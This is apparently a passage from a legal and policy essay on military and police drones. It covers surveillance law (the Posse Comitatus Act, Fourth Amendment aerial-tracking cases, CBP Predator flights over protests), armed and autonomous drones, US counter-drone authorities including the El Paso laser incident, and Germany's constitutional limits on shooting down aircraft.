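Higher courts have since ruled against the president on the related question of his power to call up the Guard. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused by 6 votes to 3 to let him deploy it in Chicago. Richardson (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* that the majority noted he had not relied on any law that makes an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that his takeover of the California Guard had probably been illegal, as Somin (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized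 National Guard in Los Angeles*. Neither ruling determines how much surveillance soldiers may carry out once they are lawfully in a city.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president use troops to enforce the law in three situations:

- a state's legislature or governor asks for them
- rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts
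- the state's authorities can't or won't protect people's constitutional rights.

Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act in Los Angeles. If he had lawfully invoked it, the Posse Comitatus Act would not have stopped soldiers from tracking suspects by drone, but the Fourth Amendment would still have limited that tracking.

Congress has also passed laws that let the Pentagon lend equipment to police and let military crews fly reconnaissance in certain cases, such as drug smuggling. Those crews may not directly take part in a search, seizure or arrest.

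### The Pentagon's own policy

The 2018 guidance sets limits beyond those in the Posse Comitatus Act. It covers any drone that the Pentagon paid for or that its personnel fly, so the Pentagon can't avoid the policy by lending a drone to someone else. The table shows how much the rules depend on who flies the drone.

| Who flies the drone | Posse Comitatus Act | 2018 Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|
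| Army crew, or Guard crew under federal command | Applies | The defense secretary must approve any help to police |
| Guard crew under a governor's command | Does not apply | The governor may approve drones of up to 1,320 pounds for search and rescue or for assessing incidents |
| City police with a borrowed military drone | Does not restrict the police | The defense secretary must approve |
| Border agency with its own drone | Does not apply | Does not apply |

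The policy mentions protests only in its rules for Guard units working for a governor. These units may not aim a drone's intelligence sensors at particular Americans without their consent, and the Department of Defense gives monitoring protesters as an example of what "would not be an appropriate use". The policy has no similar sentence about missions the defense secretary approves, so he could approve a flight over a protest without breaking it. The flight would still have to comply with the Posse Comitatus Act and the Constitution.

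Such flights used to be rare. The Pentagon's inspector general counted fewer than 20 requests from civil authorities for drone support between 2006 and 2015, including ones the Pentagon refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The Federation later described the 2018 guidance as still in effect, citing a military manual from February 2021, but it is unclear whether the guidance still applies. A defense secretary can replace the guidance by signing another memorandum, as James Mattis did with the 2015 version.

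### The Fourth Amendment from the air

The Fourth Amendment protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police carry out a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they usually need a warrant for that. If a court decides that their surveillance was not a search, police need neither a warrant nor a reason to suspect anybody.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police had heard that a man was growing marijuana behind two high fences. They flew over his garden in a private plane at 1,000 feet and saw the plants with the naked eye. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because any member of the public flying over could have seen the same thing.

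In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Court went further, again finding no search when a sheriff's officer looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter at 400 feet. But the fifth vote came from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who thought the answer should depend on whether the public regularly flies at that height. Her test is harder to apply to drones. Hobbyists often fly them below 400 feet, which might suggest that nobody can expect privacy from above any more, although few people expect a neighbour's drone to hover over their garden for an hour.

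Both cases involved a brief look at one place, whereas *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) involved a long record of one man's movements. Investigators obtained 127 days of location data from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, with about 100 points a day. The Court held that getting a week or more of such records is a search, although anyone could have seen Carpenter on the street at any moment. Nobody could have followed him for four months, and the records let police reconstruct where he had been even before they suspected him.

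A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to aircraft in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes over the city for up to 12 hours a day, photographing about 32 square miles every second. The city argued that each person appeared only as a dot, which doesn't identify anyone, and that the planes lost track of people at night. The court said police could follow a dot to the house where the person spent the night, or match it with footage from a camera on the ground. It held that looking through the stored pictures to follow people's movements was a search. The decision binds federal courts in only five states, from Maryland to South Carolina, and other courts may disagree.

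In June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the case for applying *Carpenter* to shorter periods. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's location history from Google. The government argued that two hours was too little to count. The majority answered, "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies" (quoted in UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026), and six justices held that obtaining the data was a search.

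Until the Supreme Court takes a case about aerial tracking, a court could reasonably decide either way on whether following someone with a drone for two hours is also a search. *Chatrie* was about records that a company had collected from a phone, including when the phone's owner was indoors. A drone takes its own pictures, mostly of people in public, and the Court in *Carpenter* expressly excluded ordinary security cameras from its ruling.

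### When software can search the footage

Before software could track people automatically, the labor of following them in video gave them some protection from surveillance. Suppose a drone films 5,000 people for four hours. An analyst following them one at a time would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, so police would follow only a few suspects. Tracking software can follow all 5,000 during the flight.

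Police can also search the recording afterwards, without starting from a suspect. They might ask for everyone who stood near a broken shop window, then trace each person backwards to a parked car and forwards to a front door. The reasoning in *Ciraolo* applies poorly here, because a passenger looking out of a plane can see a crowd but can't tell where each person lives. This is the kind of surveillance Anthropic had in mind when it told the Pentagon that existing law had not caught up with AI.

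One possible rule is that flying overhead and recording is not a search, but using the recording to follow a particular person is. The Baltimore decision gives this rule some support, since the court objected to police *accessing* the stored pictures. The rule would let police film a march in case of a riot but require a warrant to trace someone home. Its weakness is that tracking software may produce everyone's route before any officer asks for one, and it is unclear whether the search would then happen when the software draws the route or when someone looks at it.

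Automatic tracking also makes mistakes that a careful analyst might catch. In a dense crowd, the software can jump from one person to another when they cross paths. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing this each minute, only about 30 per cent of tracks will stay on the right person for two hours. The other 70 per cent might lead police to the wrong person's home.

### Predators over Minneapolis and Los Angeles

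US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flies MQ-9 drones, also called Predators, along the border. On 29 May 2020, four days after a police officer killed George Floyd, Business Insider reported that CBP had flown one over the protests in Minneapolis. A plane tracker quoted in TWZ's *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles* had spotted the drone circling at 20,000 feet after it took off from an air force base in North Dakota. In a public records request, *Aerial Surveillance of Protests* (2020), EPIC asked CBP for its flight logs and any video of the protests.

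In June 2025, at least two Predator drones circled Los Angeles during the protests against immigration raids. 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles* reports that they flew without call signs at first, which made them harder to identify. CBP acknowledged the flights only after 404 Media found them in flight data and air traffic control recordings, and said they were supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The journalist Steve Fisher reported that tracking experts identified at least four more days of flights after the first weekend, and that the Los Angeles flights were the first by Predators over American protests since 2020.

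CBP had already flown its drones for ICE about 50 times in the year to March 2025, according to 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*. The logs may include smaller models than the Predator.

CBP is a civilian agency, so neither the Posse Comitatus Act nor the Pentagon's drone policy applied to its crews in either city. An Air Force crew would have needed the defense secretary's approval. The separation between civilian and military operations was less clear in Los Angeles, because the live video went to the military as well as ICE, according to KFI AM 640's *Predator Drones Monitor Protests, Sparking Civil Liberties Concerns* (2025), which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. Soldiers who used the video to protect themselves were probably within the law. If they had used it to direct arrests, they would have been doing police work, even though CBP flew the drones.

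Under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, filming a crowd in the street from an aircraft was probably not a search. Supporters of the flights can also point out that some protesters were violent, and that a view from above helps officers avoid being surrounded. CBP said the drones supported officer safety and had no facial recognition, according to Flying's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA*.

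That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because an agency can run facial recognition on a recording later, using a different computer. Senator Markey's office warned of this possibility in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security. The office accepted that extraordinary circumstances might justify drone flights over protests but argued that such flights could intimidate people out of speaking freely. A face filmed from 20,000 feet may be too blurred to recognise, but software could still follow the person to a street camera with a better view.

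People who stay away from a protest because they fear drone surveillance will have trouble suing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters challenged the Army's surveillance of civilians, which had grown after the assassination of Martin Luther King. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the protesters had not shown a specific injury beyond feeling discouraged from speaking. Someone the police arrest can ask a judge to exclude drone evidence from the trial, but thousands of others in the crowd will never have a trial and may never learn that a drone tracked them.

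### Armed drones and deadly force

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon unless the FAA has authorised it. The section has no general exception for police. The fine is up to $25,000 for each violation. A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury, which clearly includes guns and bombs. Whether a stun gun counts is less certain, since it rarely kills but can make someone fall from a roof.

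North Dakota had already passed a law on armed police drones in 2015. The bill's sponsor wanted to ban all weapons, but after police lobbying the legislature banned only lethal ones. The law still allowed drones with tear gas, rubber bullets or stun guns. State law can't override section 363, though, so a North Dakota police force would still need FAA approval to arm a drone with any of these weapons that could cause serious injury.

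The clearest ban on the military flying armed drones at home is in a Pentagon directive on helping civil authorities. It lets the defense secretary approve unarmed drones during unrest, but the use of armed ones "is not authorized", The Washington Times (2014) reported. The 2018 guidance lists the same directive among the rules for supporting police.

If police were allowed to put a gun on a drone, the Fourth Amendment would limit when they could fire it. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone, and that they must give a warning if feasible. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court added that judges should assess force from the viewpoint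 of a reasonable officer on the scene, allowing for split-second decisions.

Police have less justification for killing someone with a remotely flown drone than in person. An officer who faces a man with a knife may have to shoot to stay alive, but a pilot two miles away is in no danger, even if the man attacks the drone. Only danger to other people can justify killing him. Dallas police relied on that justification in 2016, when they used a remote-controlled ground robot to kill a gunman with explosives. He had already killed five officers and was threatening to kill more. Because people decided to attack him, the case supports remote force in an extreme emergency but not autonomous force.

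### Could a machine recognise an imminent threat?

The strongest case for an autonomous police weapon is probably a school shooting. Concrete walls block the drone's radio link to its operator. The police already know that someone in the building is killing people, so the drone has to find the person who is firing rather than judge a stranger's intentions. It might do this well with a camera and a microphone. More people could die with every minute that officers take to reach the shooter.

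Even here, the drone could easily shoot the wrong person. A plainclothes officer firing back produces the same flashes and sounds as the gunman. A teacher who has just wrestled the gun away is holding the weapon the software is meant to detect. The gunman may drop his gun and raise his hands. The drone could play a recorded warning, but it would have to interpret his response and determine whether he had heard the warning over the fire alarm.

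A court would also have to decide whose judgement to assess, since software has no beliefs that could be reasonable or unreasonable. The obvious candidate is the officer who launched the drone. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the circumstances leading up to a shooting, not just the moment of the threat. They could examine whether the officer knew how often the software made mistakes and who else was in the building. But the officer can't know at launch whether a particular person will be dangerous minutes later.

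So an autonomous weapon might meet the test in a few extreme emergencies, if its software had proved very reliable and nobody could reach the gunman or restore the link in time, but it could not on ordinary patrol, where it would have to judge strangers' intentions. Even in the school, police could try a drone that blocked the gunman's path or blinded him with smoke, so that a mistake would be much less likely to kill a teacher.

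### A borrowed drone over a protest

Suppose a city expects 10,000 people at a march, and its police ask the Army for help. The Army lends them a 40-pound drone and a sergeant to fly it. Software on the drone tracks people in the crowd, compares their faces with those of ten people wanted for vandalism, and sends the location of each match to officers' phones.

Congress lets the Pentagon lend equipment to police, but under a 2018 Pentagon policy the defense secretary must personally approve lending even a small drone. If someone lends one without his approval, military superiors can discipline those responsible. A protester probably couldn't win a lawsuit over the missing approval alone, because the policy is an internal instruction.

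The sergeant must follow FAA rules and any conditions for flying over a crowd. Those conditions protect the marchers from a falling drone but don't regulate the use of its camera.

The march is in a public street, so filming it is almost certainly not a search under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*. If police chose this march because of its message, the marchers might have a First Amendment claim, but *Laird* requires them to show a real injury.

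After the march, the drone follows one woman to a clinic and then home, which takes two hours. The law is less settled on this tracking than on the other steps. Police would argue that an officer could have followed her on foot. She would answer that no officer could have followed everyone in the crowd at once, and that *Chatrie* protected two hours of location data. Her argument would be strongest in the states covered by the Baltimore decision. She would be more likely to win if the software had stored everyone's routes and police had picked hers out the next day.

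The Supreme Court has not decided whether comparing faces in a public crowd with a watchlist is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and state and city rules differ. Accuracy matters whether or not it is a search. If a crowd of about 10,000 includes ten wanted people, and the software finds nine of them but wrongly matches one in every 1,000 others, it gives officers the locations of about 19 people, ten of whom are innocent.

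**The message to officers.** The sergeant is now helping police find particular people to arrest. This seems closer to the Navy agent's investigation than to the Air Force's report of a strange aircraft, so it may well violate the Posse Comitatus Act. It would be a poor defence for the Army to say that he only keeps the drone in the air while the software does the rest, because he is flying it only to help the police. If the police trained one of their own officers to fly the drone, the objection under the Act would mostly disappear, although the surveillance would be the same.

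An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. A match that is wrong about half the time might justify a closer look at the photograph and a few questions, but an officer who arrests everyone the software picks out will probably arrest several people illegally. If one of them runs away, officers may chase her but may not shoot her, from the ground or from a drone, because a fleeing person wanted for vandalism is not threatening anyone's life.

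## Stopping drones in domestic airspace

American law restricts both how officials fly their own drones and what they may do about other people's. Jamming or shooting down a drone can be a federal crime, even when it is hovering over an air base, unless Congress has exempted the person who does it. Congress widened those exemptions in December 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to approve counter-drone equipment faster. Earlier, in February 2026, a dispute over an anti-drone laser had apparently led the aviation authority to close the airspace around El Paso, Texas, which gave reason to worry about moving too fast.

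### How many drones, and how many mistakes

US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, counted 230 drone incursions over military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *With daily drone incursions over bases, NORTHCOM takes aim through Falcon Peak* (2025). General Gregory Guillot, who leads the command, put the rate at one to two a day but didn't know whether the increase came from more drones or only from more equipment to detect them. Vincent's *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (2026) quotes a contractor who gave the same rate this December, and reports that exact counts are mostly classified or unresolved.

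The best-known incursions were at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where drones appeared night after night in December 2023. Guillot later told senators that the main danger from such flights was surveillance of sensitive equipment, but his command declined to say who was flying them, according to The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights*. He thinks most of the people flying drones over American bases are hobbyists who don't know the rules. As of autumn 2025, officials had not linked any of the flights to a foreign government.

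Drones also fly over crowds. Federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the American venues of the football World Cup by 20 June 2026, nine days into the tournament, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

None of these totals shows how many sightings were mistaken. The clearest American evidence on that comes from New Jersey, where a wave of sightings in late 2024 brought the FBI more than 5,000 reports but only about 100 leads. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

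Europe had a similar wave of sightings in 2025. Copenhagen's airport stopped flights for nearly four hours on 22 September, and Munich's closed on two consecutive nights in early October. Sightings over Belgian airports and military bases followed. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 European incidents from that autumn and found no confirmed drone in most of them. Some of the unconfirmed sightings may still have been real, because a small drone may not show up on radar. But the number of sightings is a poor measure of hostile activity, since it also rises when people are frightened or new sensors are installed.

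### Why stopping a drone can be a crime

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can violate the same statute as sabotaging an airliner and carry a sentence of up to 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists laws that other methods can break. Reading the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate the Wiretap Act, and taking over the drone's controls may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Interfering with satellite navigation may also be a crime.

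Section 333 of the Communications Act also restricts jamming, because it forbids deliberate interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. A stadium guard who sees a drone above the crowd can photograph it and call the police, but would probably break the law by switching on a jammer.

Congress has made its exceptions by listing the laws that certain officials may disregard. The list covers aircraft piracy, aircraft sabotage, computer crime, satellite interference, wiretapping and the recording of communications data, but not Section 333. That omission matters a great deal for local police but not for federal agencies, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, considers federal agencies outside that section.

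In July 2026, an FCC bureau ruled that police who follow the new federal rules share the federal government's immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC in August to reconsider, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains. CTIA argues that Congress chose not to exempt police from Section 333, and that only agents of the federal government can share its immunity. The wording of the list supports CTIA. But Congress expressly allowed police to disrupt a drone's radio control, and that permission would achieve little if Section 333 still prohibited it.

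The FCC also gave police permission to transmit on the necessary frequencies for 180 days. If that period began on the release date, 2 July, the permission will expire at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC renews it.

### Who may act

Three groups now have exceptions that allow them to detect and track a drone, warn its pilot, disrupt its control signals, take it over, confiscate it, or use reasonable force to destroy it. The exceptions differ in where they apply and who may operate the equipment.

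| | Armed forces | Justice and Homeland Security | State and local police, prison officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 130i | 6 U.S.C. 124n | 6 U.S.C. 124n, as extended by the SAFER SKIES Act |
| Where | "Covered" facilities tied to 11 kinds of mission | Covered facilities, and elsewhere if necessary to enforce the law or protect the public | Wherever a drone credibly threatens people, property, large events, critical infrastructure or prisons |
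| Operators | Troops, civilian staff and trained contractors | Authorised staff | Certified officers and employees, but no contractors |
| Main safeguards | Coordination with the FAA, a warning where practicable, limits on keeping intercepted signals, public reports | Coordination with the FAA and similar privacy limits | A credible threat, a proportionate response, notice to the FAA, a report within 48 hours |

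The hardest question for the armed forces has been which bases count as covered. Guillot said in early 2025 that only about half were, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Top Northcom, NORAD Officer Highlights Trio of Homeland Security Concerns*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases* (2026) reports that Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where three-quarters of the world's F-35 pilots train, was not among them. Every base is allowed to defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, but a drone that only circles and films may show neither.

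The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on the subject, some of which contradicted each other. One policy required bases to buy and test counter-drone equipment before applying for permission to use it.

Two changes in December 2025 dealt with part of this. Hegseth told commanders to treat any unauthorised drone surveillance of a base as a threat, and let senior service leaders decide which facilities are covered. Congress then extended the law to any military property that is normally closed to the public and that the defense secretary certifies, site by site, as critical to national defence. The whole authority expires on 31 December 2030, under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*.

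### The rules for local police

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave state and local officers counter-drone powers that only federal agencies had held. Officers must pass an online course before they can detect drones by intercepting their signals. To stop drones, they must also complete a two-week course run by the FBI, or a shorter one for prisons. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police forces.

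The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026) contains the detailed rules for stopping a drone. An officer must first have a present reason to think the particular drone is dangerous. Earlier flights at the same place can support that judgement but aren't enough alone. The officer must choose the least disruptive method that will work, and may not act if falling debris or radio interference would endanger the public more than the drone does.

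The police force must also notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system for stopping drones. An airliner approaching a runway at 250 kilometres an hour covers about 21 kilometres in that time, so this notice could arrive too late to protect it. The notice that police must file before each operation is the more useful safeguard. According to PolicyRisk, anyone who acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000.

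Protests are a difficult case. Police may not use these powers solely to interfere with people exercising their First Amendment rights, and may not treat protected activity as evidence of a threat, but flying in restricted airspace can be such evidence. If the FAA restricted the airspace over a march, police could cite the airspace violation, rather than the filming, as a reason to consider stopping a journalist's drone that was filming them. Courts would then have to examine why the FAA imposed the restriction.

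### Finding the drone

Defenders usually combine several kinds of sensor. Radar works in the dark and at long range but can confuse a small drone with a bird. Radio receivers can sometimes locate the pilot as well as the drone, but they detect nothing if the drone sends no signals. In that case, microphones can still pick up the sound of its rotors. Cameras help an operator identify the object, unless there is fog.

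Breaking Defense reported that one small camera at Northern Command's 2025 exercise, Falcon Peak, could detect the smallest drones from about 1.5 kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in about 54 seconds. In that time, the defenders have to decide whether the drone is dangerous, check for other aircraft, and choose a way to stop it.

Local police need the new federal certificate to use a receiver that intercepts a drone's control signals. They can use cameras, microphones and radar without it, although radar may need a radio licence. These are also the sensors that work against autonomous drones.

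### Four ways to stop it

A jammer blocks the pilot's signals, the drone's satellite navigation or both. Depending on its programming, the drone may then land, hover, fly home or continue to its target. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) points out that jamming can also disrupt the navigation, radar and communications of passing airliners. CTIA worries about the phones and other licensed radios nearby. It wants police to coordinate with the networks before jamming and be ready to stop at once if the jamming causes interference.

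A takeover system imitates the pilot's commands and lands the drone somewhere safe. This is usually the best result for people below, and it leaves investigators an intact aircraft. But defenders need to know how that model of drone's radio link works, and a drone that navigates by itself may have no link to take over.

Interceptors hit the drone, catch it in a net or shoot at it. Northern Command's mobile kit includes the Anvil, a small drone made by Anduril that steers itself into the target. It works against a drone with no radio link, but both aircraft may fall. A drone that loses power at a height of 120 metres while flying at 15 metres a second will land about 75 metres farther on, ignoring air resistance, so guards who hit it just before it reaches a stadium might drop it on the crowd. A two-kilogram drone falling at 20 metres a second hits as hard as the same weight dropped from about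 20 metres up.

A high-energy laser heats part of the drone until it fails. The laser fires no shells that could fall to the ground, but the drone still falls, and any part of the beam that misses continues into the sky, where it could injure a pilot's eyes or damage an aircraft's sensors. A Northern Command test official told Breaking Defense that a laser might even disrupt a satellite in low orbit.

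Guillot told the Senate in March 2026 that his forces could defeat about a quarter of the drones they detected, up from almost none a year earlier (Military Times, 2026). The figure is low partly because many bases had no counter-drone equipment or no permission to use it, so it doesn't measure how often the equipment fails.

### The El Paso closure

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered the airspace around El Paso closed for ten days, but lifted the order within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the Pentagon had "acted swiftly" against "a cartel drone incursion" and had neutralised the threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026).

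Unnamed officials gave reporters a different account. In ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026), several people described a clash between agencies over a laser from a nearby Army base. Homeland Security staff had fired it days earlier at an object that one source said was a balloon. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a US official told NPR the Pentagon had allowed the border agency to use the laser against a suspected cartel drone. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) at the Associated Press also traced the closure to the Pentagon's plans for the laser, citing three people familiar with the matter.

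The second account is more convincing. It comes from several news organisations with their own sources, and it explains why the closure was set for ten days. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February, and ASIS International notes that a ten-day closure would have lasted until just after that meeting. Cartels do fly drones across the border, and there may have been an incursion that week as well, but one that was already over would not have required a ten-day closure.

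The laser's target is less certain. Sources also told the *New York Times* that it was a party balloon. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports only that the firing did not hit a target.

OPB reported a second mistake later the same month, when the military used a laser to bring down one of the border agency's drones about 50 miles from the first site. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, and commercial flights continued. Three senior House Democrats said their heads were "exploding over the news". As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the military destroyed an aircraft from its own side, though nobody was on board this one. To avoid the mistake, the crew needed to know which other agencies were flying nearby, and a better laser would not have helped with that.

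### The Pentagon's orders to move faster

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum telling officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The Pentagon released it on 2 October. Officials must explain any refusal in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against drones. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that applicants must notify Hegseth's office if an official hasn't decided within 30 days. Officials should grant temporary or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates a new risk.

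A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), it directs officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The corrections were minor and mostly changed which lawyers receive the legal reviews.

These orders are a reasonable response to the Inspector General's findings. A base that has waited months for permission to use a tested jammer gains nothing from a second identical review. But the orders also pressure officials who want another month to find out whether a laser can blind an airline pilot. The problem at El Paso was that someone used the weapon before the FAA finished assessing it.

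An agreement that five federal departments announced on 9 November may help with this. Under it, the FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems, provide data on any danger, and restrict the airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. The departments haven't published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether the FAA can stop a deployment or only keep aeroplanes out of its way. In the announcement, Hegseth said the military had shown at the southern border that lasers can operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". The events of February make that claim hard to accept without more evidence.

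### When the defence fires by itself

Whether a counter-drone system is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or software chooses its target. If a soldier selects a drone and an Anvil interceptor steers itself into it, the system is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If software launches an Anvil at any unidentified drone that crosses the fence, the system is autonomous, even if a soldier can call the interceptor back. A jammer that automatically picks out a drone and attacks its signal would also be autonomous. A jammer that blocks a frequency all day probably wouldn't be, because it doesn't select a target, although it might interfere more with other people's signals nearby.

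The Directive exempts many of these defences from its senior reviews, but local police face a much stricter rule. The federal regulation requires a certified person to give the command that stops the drone, not just supervise someone else who gives it. A superior may order the operator to hold fire, but may not order them to act if the operator thinks the conditions aren't met. American police therefore need a human decision to jam even a toy drone, while the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack people without a human decision on each target.

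The best argument for automatic defence is that many drones might arrive at once. If 30 drones crossed a base's fence within a minute, an operator who needed 15 seconds for each could deal with only four in that time. Ukraine used more than 100 drones in Operation Spiderweb, and Guillot acknowledged that a base would at first have to face a surprise attack like that alone. Northern Command's kit takes up to 24 hours to arrive and includes only about half a dozen Anvils, so automation would help little without many more interceptors.

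People tolerate automatic attacks on objects more easily than attacks on people because a destroyed drone can be replaced. The objection that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill doesn't apply when nobody is on board. Identifying targets is also easier for software in closed airspace, where almost anything that flies is out of place, than in a street, where it would have to judge what a stranger intends.

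But a system that aims only at objects can still hurt people. The drone may fall on someone, the laser may continue past it, and the target may turn out to be a piloted light aircraft. Suppose a system near a city tracks 1,000 birds, balloons and small aircraft a day and wrongly classifies one in 1,000 as a hostile drone. If it fired automatically, it would attack one harmless object a day on average. All American bases together report only one or two drone incursions a day, so nearly everything this one system attacked would probably be harmless. Automatic fire is much easier to justify on a remote missile range with no air traffic than at a base beside an airport.

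### Germany's constitutional limits

The legal problem is different in Germany, where the constitution limits what soldiers may do inside the country and the courts have ruled on whether the state may shoot down an aircraft with innocent people aboard.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner as a last resort. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that shooting down the plane to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their human dignity, even if they would probably die anyway. It also held that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use specifically military weapons when helping the police in a disaster.

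The first objection doesn't apply to drones, because the court said that shooting down an uncrewed aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, would be compatible with human dignity. The second did apply, but the court relaxed it in 2012 by allowing military weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. Soldiers still had little legal scope to shoot at a single drone over an airport, which may be dangerous but not catastrophic.

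The closures in Munich increased the pressure to change the law. In October 2025, the German cabinet approved a reform of the federal police law to give officers explicit powers to detect and stop drones, including by jamming or shooting them down. In November, it approved an amendment to the Aviation Security Act under which soldiers helping the police could use weapons against a drone to prevent an especially serious accident. Police would remain responsible for ordinary cases, such as a tourist filming a runway.

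In the United States, a soldier's power to stop a drone depends mainly on whether Congress has passed a law that covers the base, while in Germany it depends on how grave the danger is and whether the police can handle it themselves. The German approach keeps soldiers out of routine policing, but it may delay the response when a drone is less than a minute away and nobody yet knows what it is carrying.

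Drones have no one aboard, so the 2006 ruling also gives a clear reason to allow shooting them down more readily than airliners. Whoever fires has to be sure that the aircraft is empty, but a blurred shape on a thermal camera might be a large drone or a microlight with a pilot. Under the court's reasoning, the state may not sacrifice that pilot to protect the people below.
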